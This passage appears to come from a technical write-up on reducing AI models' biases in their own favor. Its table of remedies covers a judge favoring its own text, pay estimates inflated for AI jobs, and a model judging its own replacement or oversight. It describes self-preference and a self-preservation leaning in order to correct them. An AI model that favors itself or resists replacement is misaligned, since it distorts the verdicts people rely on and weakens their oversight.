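For numerical estimates, a developer may not need to change the model or find a direction in its activations. Dividing pay estimates by 1.11 for AI jobs and by 1.035 for matched jobs would remove the average overestimates that Trabelsi and colleagues measured. Individual estimates would still be wrong, and the correction would need updating for each model.

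### Which remedy to try first

Steering needs fewer examples than most fine-tuning, and a developer can turn it off or apply it only to certain questions. It makes the most sense when the texts are too confidential to send to an outside judge, or when there are too few reliable verdicts to train on. The table gives suggested starting points for different judgments and levels of access to the model. Every measurement in the last column should use new questions and include random vectors for comparison.

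| Judgment | Access to text only | Fine-tuning, but no access to activations | Full access to weights and activations | What would justify steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own text against another model's | Use a judge from another family, or swap synonyms and split the verdict into parts | If no outside judge is available, train on checked verdicts, including ones where the judge's own text is better | The same, then compare the result with an authorship vector | The judge picks its own losing texts more often than another model's, and the vector corrects more verdicts than it spoils |
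| Model-written text against a person's | Ask people to judge a sample, and use recorded outcomes where they exist | Train on people's verdicts | The same, then try a vector for model-written style | Agreement with people rises, including on pairs where they prefer the model's text |
| AI as a field | Correct numerical estimates from records; for advice, state the facts and compare matched prompts | Train on recorded outcomes | Use JUSSA with a vector for favoring AI | The vector closes the gap between matched prompts, and the score for the non-AI option stays the same |
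| Its own replacement or oversight | Ask as an outside arbiter with neutral names, and leave the decision to a person | Train on cases with a clearly better system, including ones where the current system should stay | The same, then test a vector for the relevant self-concept | Verdicts in the deployed role move toward the arbiter's, and the model still rejects worse replacements |
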